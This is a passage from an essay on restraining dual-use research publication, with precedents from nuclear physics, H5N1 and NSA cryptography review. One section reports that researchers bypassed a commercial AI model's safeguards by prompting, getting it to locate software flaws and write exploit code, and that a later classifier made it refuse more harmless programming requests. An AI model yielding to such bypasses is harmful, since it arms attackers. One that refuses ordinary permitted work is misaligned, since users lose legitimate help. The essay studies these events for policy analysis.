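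President Reagan adopted the panel's general approach in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide for universities and companies negotiating research contracts, explains that the directive makes classification the means of controlling federally funded fundamental research when national security requires it. Agencies may not restrict how researchers conduct or report such research if it is unclassified, except as statutes provide.

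The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in 2001, the Pentagon told its departments in 2010 not to restrict fundamental research in ways that conflict with it, and Berkeley Lab's current guidance still cites it. But the directive is weaker than a statute because a president could replace it without Congress. Its exception for statutes allows for export controls. It also covers only federally funded research, so it does not help a company that pays for its own safety work.

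### Prior restraint

The First Amendment to the US Constitution gives stronger protection to researchers who have no contract with the government. It protects them against prior restraints, which are government orders that forbid speech in advance. In 1971 the Nixon administration sought such an order to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three, because any prior restraint carries "a heavy presumption" against its validity.

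The presumption is not absolute. In 1931 the Court suggested that the government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships, and in 1979 a judge temporarily barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government is most likely to succeed in blocking publication when it would directly cause grave harm.

An explanation of how refusal works would be hard to suppress on those grounds. Someone would have to apply it to a model and then use the model to do harm, and other ways to remove refusal already exist. The government would have a much better argument for suppressing a tested recipe for a dangerous virus. Legal protection is less certain for software than for prose, although *Bernstein v. United States*, a 1990s lawsuit over encryption code, gave people who publish software some support.

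The ITAR can restrict publication even when no court has decided whether the restriction is constitutional. In 2013 the State Department told the company Defense Distributed to remove its design files for printable guns from the internet while officials decided whether the ITAR covered them. The department maintained that publishers need approval before they release information the ITAR covers to the public. The company sued, arguing that this was a prior restraint. In 2016 an appeals court refused to suspend the restrictions during the lawsuit, without deciding whether they were constitutional, and the government settled in 2018. An AI researcher who posted code for a weapon's targeting system could face a similar delay.

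Researchers with a defence tie may have given up some of this protection. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, signed an agreement to show the agency anything he wrote about it, then published a book without doing so. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his profits, even though the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. Military laboratory staff who sign similar agreements are in much the same position.

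The law limits what the government can demand from people who accept its money. In 1991 a federal judge struck down a contract that required Stanford University researchers to get a health agency's approval before they discussed preliminary results on an artificial heart. That was a single trial court's decision about a civilian agency, and a defence sponsor could make a stronger argument for secrecy.

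The protection therefore depends a good deal on who is publishing and what they have signed. It is harder to stop a civilian group from publishing a dangerous recipe than to stop a contractor from publishing a harmless result.

### The Fable 5 export controls

In June 2026 the government applied export controls to an AI model after testers found a weakness in its safeguards. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, both built on the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

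According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards through prompting and have it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The government learned of the researchers' report, and on the afternoon of Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

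Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence. BIS can do this immediately, without proposing a rule and inviting comments. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

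The two sides disagreed about how serious the finding was. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. It later reported that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

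If Anthropic's tests were right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they could not get elsewhere, and the government's response was out of proportion. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the government did not publish its evidence. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon also makes the government's motive harder to judge. Rozenshtein notes that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, celebrated the order as proof that his department had been right to drop the company.

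The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, whereas someone who uses a model online sees only its answers. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but its order covered all foreign nationals. The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. According to the essay, it is doubtful that this possibility amounts to a release.

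Rozenshtein thinks the government had a plausible framework, at least for model weights and perhaps for particular dangerous outputs. He is less sure that it covers every use of a model by a foreigner. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued the US government on June 23. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports the company's argument that the order went beyond what the export-control statute allows. On June 26, Commerce let selected US organisations use Mythos again. The letter making that change, quoted by Tech Policy Press, also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which made the case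 much less urgent.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also made Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised the government early access to important new models, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and copies of its reports on misuse before publication. Officials have no stated power to stop Anthropic from publishing those reports.

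Commerce restricted the model, not the Amazon researchers' report, so the order was not a prior restraint on them. It still interrupted safety research, because outside evaluators lost access along with everyone else for more than two weeks. Rozenshtein also warned that a control on foreign staff could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem.

It may also make testers and companies more cautious about sharing what they find. Testers now know that reporting one weakness can lead to all users losing access to a model, and developers have a stronger reason to control what their testers tell the government. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating such findings. They propose to score a bypass on how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, and how easy it is to use and to discover.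 An agreed scale would help officials tell minor findings from serious ones, but companies with products to sell should not be the only ones to write it.

Commerce could repeat its June action even though model weights came off the control list in November. It did not rely on the entry for model weights in June, and BIS can still send "is informed" letters.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

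British and European export rules also cover technical information, but they depend less on nationality and apply mainly when information leaves the territory. A British company can therefore usually show test results to an American colleague in its London office without a licence, but may need one to email the same results to New York. Sharing information within the territory can still require a licence if the person sharing it knows that it will serve a weapons programme. The UK also screens many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they arrive.

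US rules can also apply to information after it leaves the country. A British reviewer who receives controlled test results from an American company may need US government permission to pass them to a colleague in France.

EU Regulation 2021/821 and the corresponding British rules exempt "basic scientific research", which means work to gain new knowledge that is not mainly directed at a practical aim. The American exclusion depends more on whether the researchers are free to publish. A university project to make a drone's image recognition more reliable could therefore count as fundamental research in the United States but not qualify for the European exemption, because its aim is practical. Interpretability research meant only to explain how networks work would qualify under both.

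Britain's Export Control Act 2002 bars ministers from using export orders to restrict ordinary scientific communication or the release of information to the public, unless the restriction is necessary and no broader than it needs to be.

British authors have weaker protection against an advance ban. The European Convention on Human Rights allows such bans if they survive close scrutiny. In the 1980s English courts temporarily stopped newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former intelligence officer. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1991 that the ban had been justified at first, but not after the book was published in the United States and anyone could read it.

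## Nuclear physics and influenza research as precedents

In 1939, some physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission out of print, but a laboratory in Paris refused to join them and published its work. The ban on *Spycatcher* likewise failed because the book was published abroad. Influenza researchers had a similar dispute in 2011 and 2012 over whether to publish two papers on bird flu.

### Szilard's attempt in 1939

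In January 1939, American physicists learned of fission, in which a uranium nucleus hit by a neutron can split and release energy. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and was living in New York, had worried about such a reaction since 1933. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share their results privately.

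Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs what happened from letters and interviews. When Szilard raised the idea with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely, and he regarded publication as basic to scientific morality. On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to warn him that a cable requesting secrecy might follow. When no cable came for weeks, Joliot and his two collaborators assumed that Szilard had given up, and in March they reported that fission releases neutrons.

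Fermi, Szilard and others at Columbia had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, a day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the journal to delay printing them.

Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Authors would still send their papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Leading British physicists agreed to support the plan, as did a group in Washington that was working on the same problem. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along with the plan.

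Joliot refused in early April. He believed in the open exchange of science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. His team might also struggle to raise money for nuclear power if it published second. He expected private copies to reach Germany anyway, and the secret already seemed to be leaking, because an American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had beaten the French to their discovery. Smyth's official US history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), attributes the refusal to a single letter in the *Physical Review*, but Weart's account is more convincing because he had the French team's recollections.

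On April 22 Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. (The true figure is about 2.5.) The estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Some of them in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began, as Szilard had feared.

The plan had a better chance than Joliot thought. He assumed that scientists everywhere were working on the question, but according to Weart only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment at the time. If both groups had kept quiet, they might have delayed the news by some months. It is hard to claim a longer delay, because German chemists had discovered fission and other physicists could have repeated the neutron experiments.

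### Journal self-censorship in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American scientists, whose country was still neutral, kept publishing. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to address secrecy, but at an April 1940 meeting an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

A few physicists were already withholding their work. Szilard had held back his own paper on how a nuclear reactor might work, and he persuaded a doctoral student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton asked Szilard whether he should publish a speculative paper about turning common uranium into a new element that would undergo fission. The paper described the easiest route to an atomic bomb. Turner thought the idea too wild to do any harm, but he agreed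 to wait.

The *Physical Review* then printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had carried out the first step of the process Turner described. They hadn't noticed its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and the protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, win support for a more systematic arrangement.

Breit worked through the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. Journal editors sent him papers they were unsure about. He circulated them to a small committee of scientists and told the editors whether to publish. The committee shared sensitive papers with a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish them eventually, with their original dates, so their authors would get credit. Within a year, 237 journals were cooperating, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in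 World War II*.

No law required this arrangement. Smyth calls it "very successful in preventing publication", but notes that most American physicists soon joined the war effort and had little to submit. The system therefore had to handle large numbers of papers only briefly. It also helped that nearly all important American physics papers went through the office of one editor, who already supported the plan.

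Delayed publication mainly hurt the researchers, who waited years for recognition. Szilard had suggested paying young physicists as compensation. The researchers who discovered plutonium at the University of California described their work in two letters to the *Physical Review*, but readers did not see the details until after the war, as Bernstein notes in *Secrets*.

Withholding papers also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then an army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, according to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. The letter was probably not decisive, since Soviet spies were already sending much better evidence.

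The censorship also missed some important work. The historian David Holloway, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), describes a paper on critical mass (the amount of material needed for an explosion) that Rudolf Peierls published in Britain after wondering whether he should. Two Soviet physicists relied on it for their own calculation, although the German invasion soon interrupted their work.

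### The withheld measurements on graphite

The best-known case of withholding concerns graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The two main candidates were graphite and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and got a very low figure, which meant a graphite reactor might work.

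Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure for carbon's neutron absorption, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who had to settle the matter, asked Fermi to keep it secret. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made their own measurement in Germany and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. German physicists turned to heavy water instead, but never obtained enough. Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing the American figure might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

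That would make Pegram's decision one of the most valuable acts of scientific secrecy. But it assumes that the Germans gave up graphite because of a mistake that Fermi's figure would have corrected. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, where they compare the wartime measurements with modern data. The table gives the figures for pure carbon in millibarns, which measure how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons. A lower figure is better for a reactor.

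| Source of the figure | Date | Absorption by carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Werner Heisenberg's prediction, Germany | 1939 | 3.0 |
| Anderson and Fermi, United States (withheld) | April 1940 | 3.0 |
| Bothe and Jensen, Germany | January 1941 | 7.5 |
| Repeat measurement, United States | 1942 | 4.9 |
| Park and colleagues' modern simulation | 2024 | 3.15 |

Heisenberg had already predicted the number that Fermi withheld. Bothe's figure was too high partly because he thought his graphite contained no boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons strongly. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron a few months later. The German army knew about the impurity when it reviewed the programme in February 1942, but judged making purer carbon "practically impossible".

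Park and colleagues think this judgement was reasonable. The German graphite contained more boron than any that Fermi's team considered. The best graphite is made from petroleum coke, but Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steelmakers needed all the coke they could get. The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too, until they found an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania. Fermi's 1940 figure was close to the truth only because errors in his method happened to cancel out the effect of impurities.

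Park and colleagues do not discuss the decision to withhold the figure. Their evidence suggests that publication would have corrected the German physicists' theory without giving them any purer graphite. Publication might still have helped them, because if they had seen Fermi's result in 1940, they could have started looking for boron earlier, while the army was still interested. After the war, a Siemens manager claimed that his company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite that year. But the Americans planned their first reactor around 250 tons of graphite, so a small quantity would have been of limited use.

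Withholding the figure therefore probably made little difference to the German programme. Pegram could not have known that, and his decision was sensible because keeping quiet had little downside when the people who most needed the figure were in his own department.

Secrecy may have done more harm on the German side. The army distributed reports only to people it thought needed them. Hanle had the explanation for Bothe's puzzling result, but Bothe apparently never learned of it directly, even though both men were working on the same material for the same programme.

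### Information secret from creation

After the war, Congress replaced voluntary restraint with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category of information called Restricted Data. It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on the production of nuclear fuel and its use for power, unless the government had declassified the information. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born classified" or "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, unlike most official secrets, which an official must first classify.

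The Act did not clearly state whether this applied to people with no connection to the government. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania who tested the limits before the law took effect. None of them had worked on the bomb. In autumn 1945 they held seminars on how it might work, using published research and Smyth's official history, and then compiled a book to show that such secrets could not last. One chapter mentioned implosion, the principle behind the Nagasaki bomb. The government did not declassify implosion until 1951.

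The authors voluntarily sent the manuscript to the War Department. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, found the chapter disturbing but advised the department not to comment, because asking for particular sentences to be removed would confirm that they were correct. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted the section removed anyway. The authors agreed to drop it, but they had already sent out 30 or 40 copies of the original.

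The courts first considered the issue in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb by the freelance writer Howard Morland. Morland had no security clearance and no access to Restricted Data. The government offered to rewrite the article, and the editors refused. On March 9 a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily blocked publication, and the ban lasted more than six months.

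*'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) explained how unusual the government's argument was. Under this argument, the government had to show only that the article fitted the legal definition of Restricted Data and that the publisher had the knowledge the statute required. It did not have to show that anyone had leaked the information or that an official had ever classified it, so a person could break the law by publishing their own ideas.

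The government dropped the case in September 1979, after a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when the government applies it to private citizens. The ban delayed the article by about half a year and made it far more famous. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the possibility that officials revealed the secret themselves by trying to suppress Morland's drawings.

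### The H5N1 papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely spreads from person to person, but it has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it. In 2011 two research groups with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported that they had produced versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*.

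The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. It wanted health officials to know that H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, which had been uncertain until then, without telling a malicious reader how to make it do so. The board could only advise, but the journals delayed publication while the argument continued.

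In January 2012 leading influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on this kind of experiment. The pause lasted until January 2013, when forty researchers declared it over, as reported in CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research*.

A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 supported full publication. The NSABB met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised manuscripts, unpublished data and a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. On Fouchier's paper, it voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

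The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The revised papers no longer appeared to describe a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. New evidence suggested that knowing the mutations could help countries monitor the virus in animals. The majority also worried that other countries would see the United States as hiding information about a shared threat, and might stop cooperating.

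The six dissenters read the same manuscript and thought it was "immediately and directly enabling" for someone who wanted to misuse it. They also doubted the benefits, because existing monitoring was too slow to catch such a virus before it spread. The two sides disagreed about what the experiment had produced and about how to weigh the risks against the benefits. Eighteen people with expert advice and secret briefings could not agree on whether the paper gave usable instructions, so a few colleagues reviewing an AI paper in an afternoon should not expect to be certain.

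Redaction also had a practical problem, because some health officials and scientists would have needed the missing details and there was no secure way to share them with only those people. The board called for a system to do this, and noted that many of the obstacles were legal.

The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent the revised paper to *Science*, even though European export law has an exemption for basic scientific research. He applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court later ruled that the licence had been necessary, but an appeal court set the ruling aside on procedural grounds.

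Both papers were in print by June 2012. The review withheld almost nothing, but it improved the manuscripts, and the board asked Fouchier not to add anything that would help someone build a more dangerous virus. The papers were delayed by several months, and related experiments stopped for a year, including some that might have helped countries prepare for a pandemic. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in September 2011, before the board saw the manuscript. The board concluded that reviewers should identify such problems early in a project, when researchers can still change the experiment.

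### The policy on dual-use research of concern

On March 29, 2012, the day the board met, the US government issued a policy based on that principle for life-sciences research that federal agencies conducted or funded. The policy used the term "dual-use research of concern" for work that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. "Dual-use" again means useful for both benefit and harm.

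A project had to meet two conditions to trigger a review. It had to involve one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium or highly pathogenic bird flu, and be likely to produce one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent more harmful, easier to transmit or resistant to treatment. A study of how Ebola damages the liver would meet only the first condition, and making a harmless laboratory bacterium resistant to a drug would meet only the second.

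A companion policy in 2014 set out what universities and other research institutions had to do:

1. The lead researcher tells the institution's review committee about any project that involves a listed agent.
2. The committee checks for the listed effects and decides whether the project is research of concern.
3. If it is, the institution notifies the funding agency within 30 days and sends it a draft risk-mitigation plan within 90.
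4. The agency approves the plan, and the committee reviews it at least once a year.

The plan might change the experiment, strengthen security or set out how the researchers would communicate their results. If these measures were not enough, the agency could ask the researchers to redact a paper voluntarily, or it could classify the work or withdraw its funding. This is consistent with the Reagan directive on fundamental research.

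A short list of agents makes a policy easy to follow but leaves gaps. The 15 listed agents included no coronavirus, for example. The US government addressed some of the gaps separately. In 2014 it paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, and in 2017 it added a review for projects that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen.

In May 2024 the White House published a single policy to replace these arrangements, dividing research into two categories. The first covered a much longer list of agents and left most of the assessment to institutions and funding agencies. The second covered work expected to produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, and required a federal department to review the work before it could go ahead. The policy also encouraged, but did not require, institutions to watch for computer models that could help someone design a dangerous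 pathogen.

The new policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. His executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the revised or replacement policy was ready. It defined this research mainly by its possible results, such as greater transmissibility, rather than by a list of agents. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-sciences grants for up to five years.

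The deadline passed in September 2025, and there was still no replacement at the start of 2026, so universities began the year under rules the government had already decided to change. Thirteen years after the H5N1 dispute, the field with the most experience of dual-use review had still not settled which experiments need it.

### How far the precedents fit AI safety research

Nuclear physicists and biologists could name the materials that worried them, but most AI safety research has no equivalent. A rule that applied to papers mentioning uranium or Ebola would catch many harmless ones but rarely miss a dangerous one. A paper about how language models represent concepts might help someone remove a safeguard, yet have a title and subject much like those of hundreds of other papers. The main exception is the evaluation of chemical and biological risks, where reviewers could directly use the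 biologists' lists of dangerous materials.

A list of effects would suit AI better than a list of materials. Reviewers could ask, for instance, whether a method removes safeguards from models that anyone can download. The 2025 order takes this approach to biology. The drawback is that people can disagree about what an experiment is likely to produce, and the H5N1 board's members disagreed even after the experiment was over.

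A born-secret rule for AI would be much worse. The nuclear rule has the merit of depending on the content of the information, regardless of who produced it. But a ban on all information about getting past a model's safeguards would cover the research that developers use to repair them. The Pennsylvania scientists and Morland also showed that such a rule is hard to enforce when outsiders can work out the secret from public sources, and many outsiders would now have AI to help them.

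Withholding results is also harder when more people can produce them. Szilard needed the agreement of only a few laboratories, and failed because one refused. Any student with a modest computer can study an open-weight model, and researchers can post papers online without an editor seeing them, so an agreement among journals would achieve little. Findings that require access to the internals of the most advanced closed models are closer to the situation in 1939, because only a few companies have that access. Those companies could agree to hold back a dangerous result, although each would worry, as Joliot did, that a competitor would publish first.

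The largest difference from AI research is that building a nuclear weapon takes scarce materials and a large workforce. German physicists with the right figure for carbon would still have needed pure graphite. The Soviet Union received detailed secrets from its spies, yet in August 1945 it did not know where it would get enough uranium, and by 1951 its bomb project involved more than 600,000 people. Withholding information from such a project adds one obstacle to several others, and can add a few months to the delay they cause. Someone who wants to strip the safeguards from an open model has already downloaded it and lacks only the method. Publishing the method therefore makes more difference, but others can also rediscover it much more easily by trial and error.

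Some physical obstacles remain. A person with a model's advice about a virus still needs a laboratory and practical skill, and a company that reads about a better way to train models still needs many chips. Withholding is more likely to be useful in those cases than for refusal. Withholding matters less for a military customer, which can usually buy the equipment and hire the experts.

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues) points out that a withheld finding can be published later, but publication cannot be undone. That is a good reason to wait when the risk is uncertain. But waiting can also have effects that later publication cannot reverse. Flerov learned something from the missing articles, and Bothe continued working without the explanation he needed. In AI safety, a developer might release a model with a flaw that someone else had found but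 not disclosed.

Researchers will also find it easier to delay publication if they do not lose credit for it. Wasil and colleagues propose private repositories that record when each finding arrived, which is close to what Weisskopf suggested to Joliot by cable. Joliot rejected Weisskopf's suggestion partly because he did not trust the other laboratories to follow it. Such a repository could prove who was first, but it would not stop a rival from publishing and taking most of the attention.

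## Cryptography as a precedent

In 1939 Szilard and his friends asked fellow physicists to keep quiet. In the 1970s American cryptographers came under similar pressure from the National Security Agency (NSA), a part of the Department of Defense that had its own uses for their work. The NSA deciphers foreign communications and protects the US government's own. Before the 1970s it had done most of the country's advanced cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers.

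Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The two sides used to have to agree on a secret key beforehand, which is practical for an embassy but not for a shop and a customer who have never met. In 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford University and his student Whitfield Diffie published the principles of public-key cryptography, which removes that need. According to an internal NSA account that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes in a history for Stanford's alumni magazine, the agency regarded the technique as classified, even though it accepted that the two men had used no secret material.

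### The 1977 letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference at Cornell University. He warned that articles on encryption might break the ITAR, the export rules for military items, and that the authors and the IEEE could face prosecution. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The agency disowned the letter. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an appendix to the Corson report, notes that a Senate committee also found Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

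The letter still led the inventors of RSA at MIT, whose public-key system later secured most encrypted internet traffic, to stop distributing their paper while lawyers looked into the matter. It also led Hellman to ask Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he could safely speak at the conference. Schwartz thought publication was legal but could not rule out a prosecution under the arms-export law. According to Hellman, Schwartz said Stanford would defend him in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. On Schwartz's advice, Hellman presented the work of two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, while they stood beside him on stage. The government took no action.

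Hellman had tried to avoid the dispute by asking NSA staff which areas of research to stay away from, but they would not tell him. This is a basic difficulty with a secret reviewer, since authors cannot follow rules they are not told.

In his memo to Schwartz, Hellman accepted that secrecy about codes had helped the Allies in the Second World War. But he argued that businesses now needed encryption too, and that poor commercial cryptography itself threatened national security. In a report for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, a contractor similarly argued that weak civilian communication systems might increasingly endanger the country.

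### The secrecy orders of 1978

The NSA's next intervention was official. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by its computer scientist George Davida. About six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida not to disclose the device's principles to anyone except federal agents, and told him he could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he did. The order gave no reasons, no end date and no route of appeal. ACM (1994), a report by a panel of the Association for Computing Machinery, attributes the order to an NSA request. Davida and his chancellor protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order in June 1978.

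A group of inventors in Seattle received a similar order in April 1978 for the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for radios. Reason's *Data Privacy*, an article sympathetic to the inventors, reports that they expected to sell it for $200, when comparable devices cost thousands. An Army official who examined the application had advised against secrecy. The NSA's lawyer told the inventors that the reasons for the order were classified.

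The government lifted that order in October, after press coverage and letters from a senator. The NSA explained that the danger was less severe than it had first thought. By then the inventors had only days left to apply for foreign patents and could afford to file only in Canada. They had also spent about $30,000 on lawyers, nearly as much as the device had cost to develop.

### The voluntary review scheme

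Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became director of the NSA the same month as Meyer's letter, first sought a law similar to the Atomic Energy Act to restrict cryptographic research. The NSA's own history describes his bill as "dead on arrival". In 1979 he warned publicly that open publication was harming national security, and that the agency would seek legal powers unless someone found another solution.

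The American Council on Education, which represents universities, then set up a nine-member study group. It included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial:

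1. The NSA consults the technical societies and decides which areas of research it wants to see.
2. Authors who choose to take part send their papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time.
3. The NSA promptly returns each paper with any changes, deletions or delays it proposes, and explains them as far as it can.
4. An author who disagrees can appeal to five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
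5. The author and the journal decide whether to comply.

Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He thought basic research was too hard to separate from knowledge that people could apply directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

The surviving figures suggest that the NSA seldom objected. By 1982 it had reviewed about 46 papers and found national security implications in two, and Wallerstein writes that everyone involved was satisfied with how those two cases ended. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) cites an NSA spokeswoman as saying that the agency approved about 93% of submissions. ACM found in 1994 that the NSA had suggested minor changes to some papers and that a few authors had agreed not to publish, but it saw no lasting harm to the field. Nobody appears to have published a complete count.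 The figures also leave out papers that authors never submitted to the NSA and research that people avoided because they expected trouble.

The NSA was not fully satisfied either. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper might be published before anyone stopped it, because authors submitted to the journal at the same time.

Accounts differ on how long the scheme lasted. Inman recalled that it lasted a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect. Both could be right if the scheme continued formally while fewer researchers took part. It had suited a field of a few dozen people, most of whom knew one another, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. As companies and foreign researchers joined the field, the NSA was less likely to see every important result.

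### Grants and customers

The NSA could also influence research through funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian research, had agreed to show the NSA proposals on cryptography. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of RSA's inventors, and suggested that they discuss funding with the NSA instead. Adleman feared that the NSA would classify his work. The NSF funded him, but if a result might need classification, he had to hold it back for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT negotiated different wording for Rivest.

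The NSA had already missed its best opportunity when it approved the earlier grant that Rivest used to develop RSA, because his proposal was too general for the reviewers to see where it would lead. Biologists later concluded that reviewers should look at projects early, while researchers can still change them, but early reviewers have much less information.

A commercial relationship may have had more effect than the formal scheme on a paper about fast encryption in software by Ralph Merkle, who worked for Xerox by 1989. Xerox decided not to publish the paper. Gilmore (1989), in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, alleged that a division of Xerox sold heavily to the NSA, and that the NSA had threatened to take its business elsewhere. Xerox confirmed that the NSA had asked it not to publish, but denied that the request had influenced its decision. The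 NSA had no record of reviewing the paper.

John Gilmore, a computer consultant, had obtained a copy of Merkle's paper from one of its reviewers. He posted it to a network of more than 8,000 sites and offered printed copies for $10, arguing that export controls did not cover published information. The incident showed that a voluntary scheme could do little to prevent publication once one person with a copy objected to the scheme. If Gilmore was right about Xerox, it also showed that a military-linked affiliation can restrict publication without any clause in a contract.

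### The export fight and *Bernstein v. United States*

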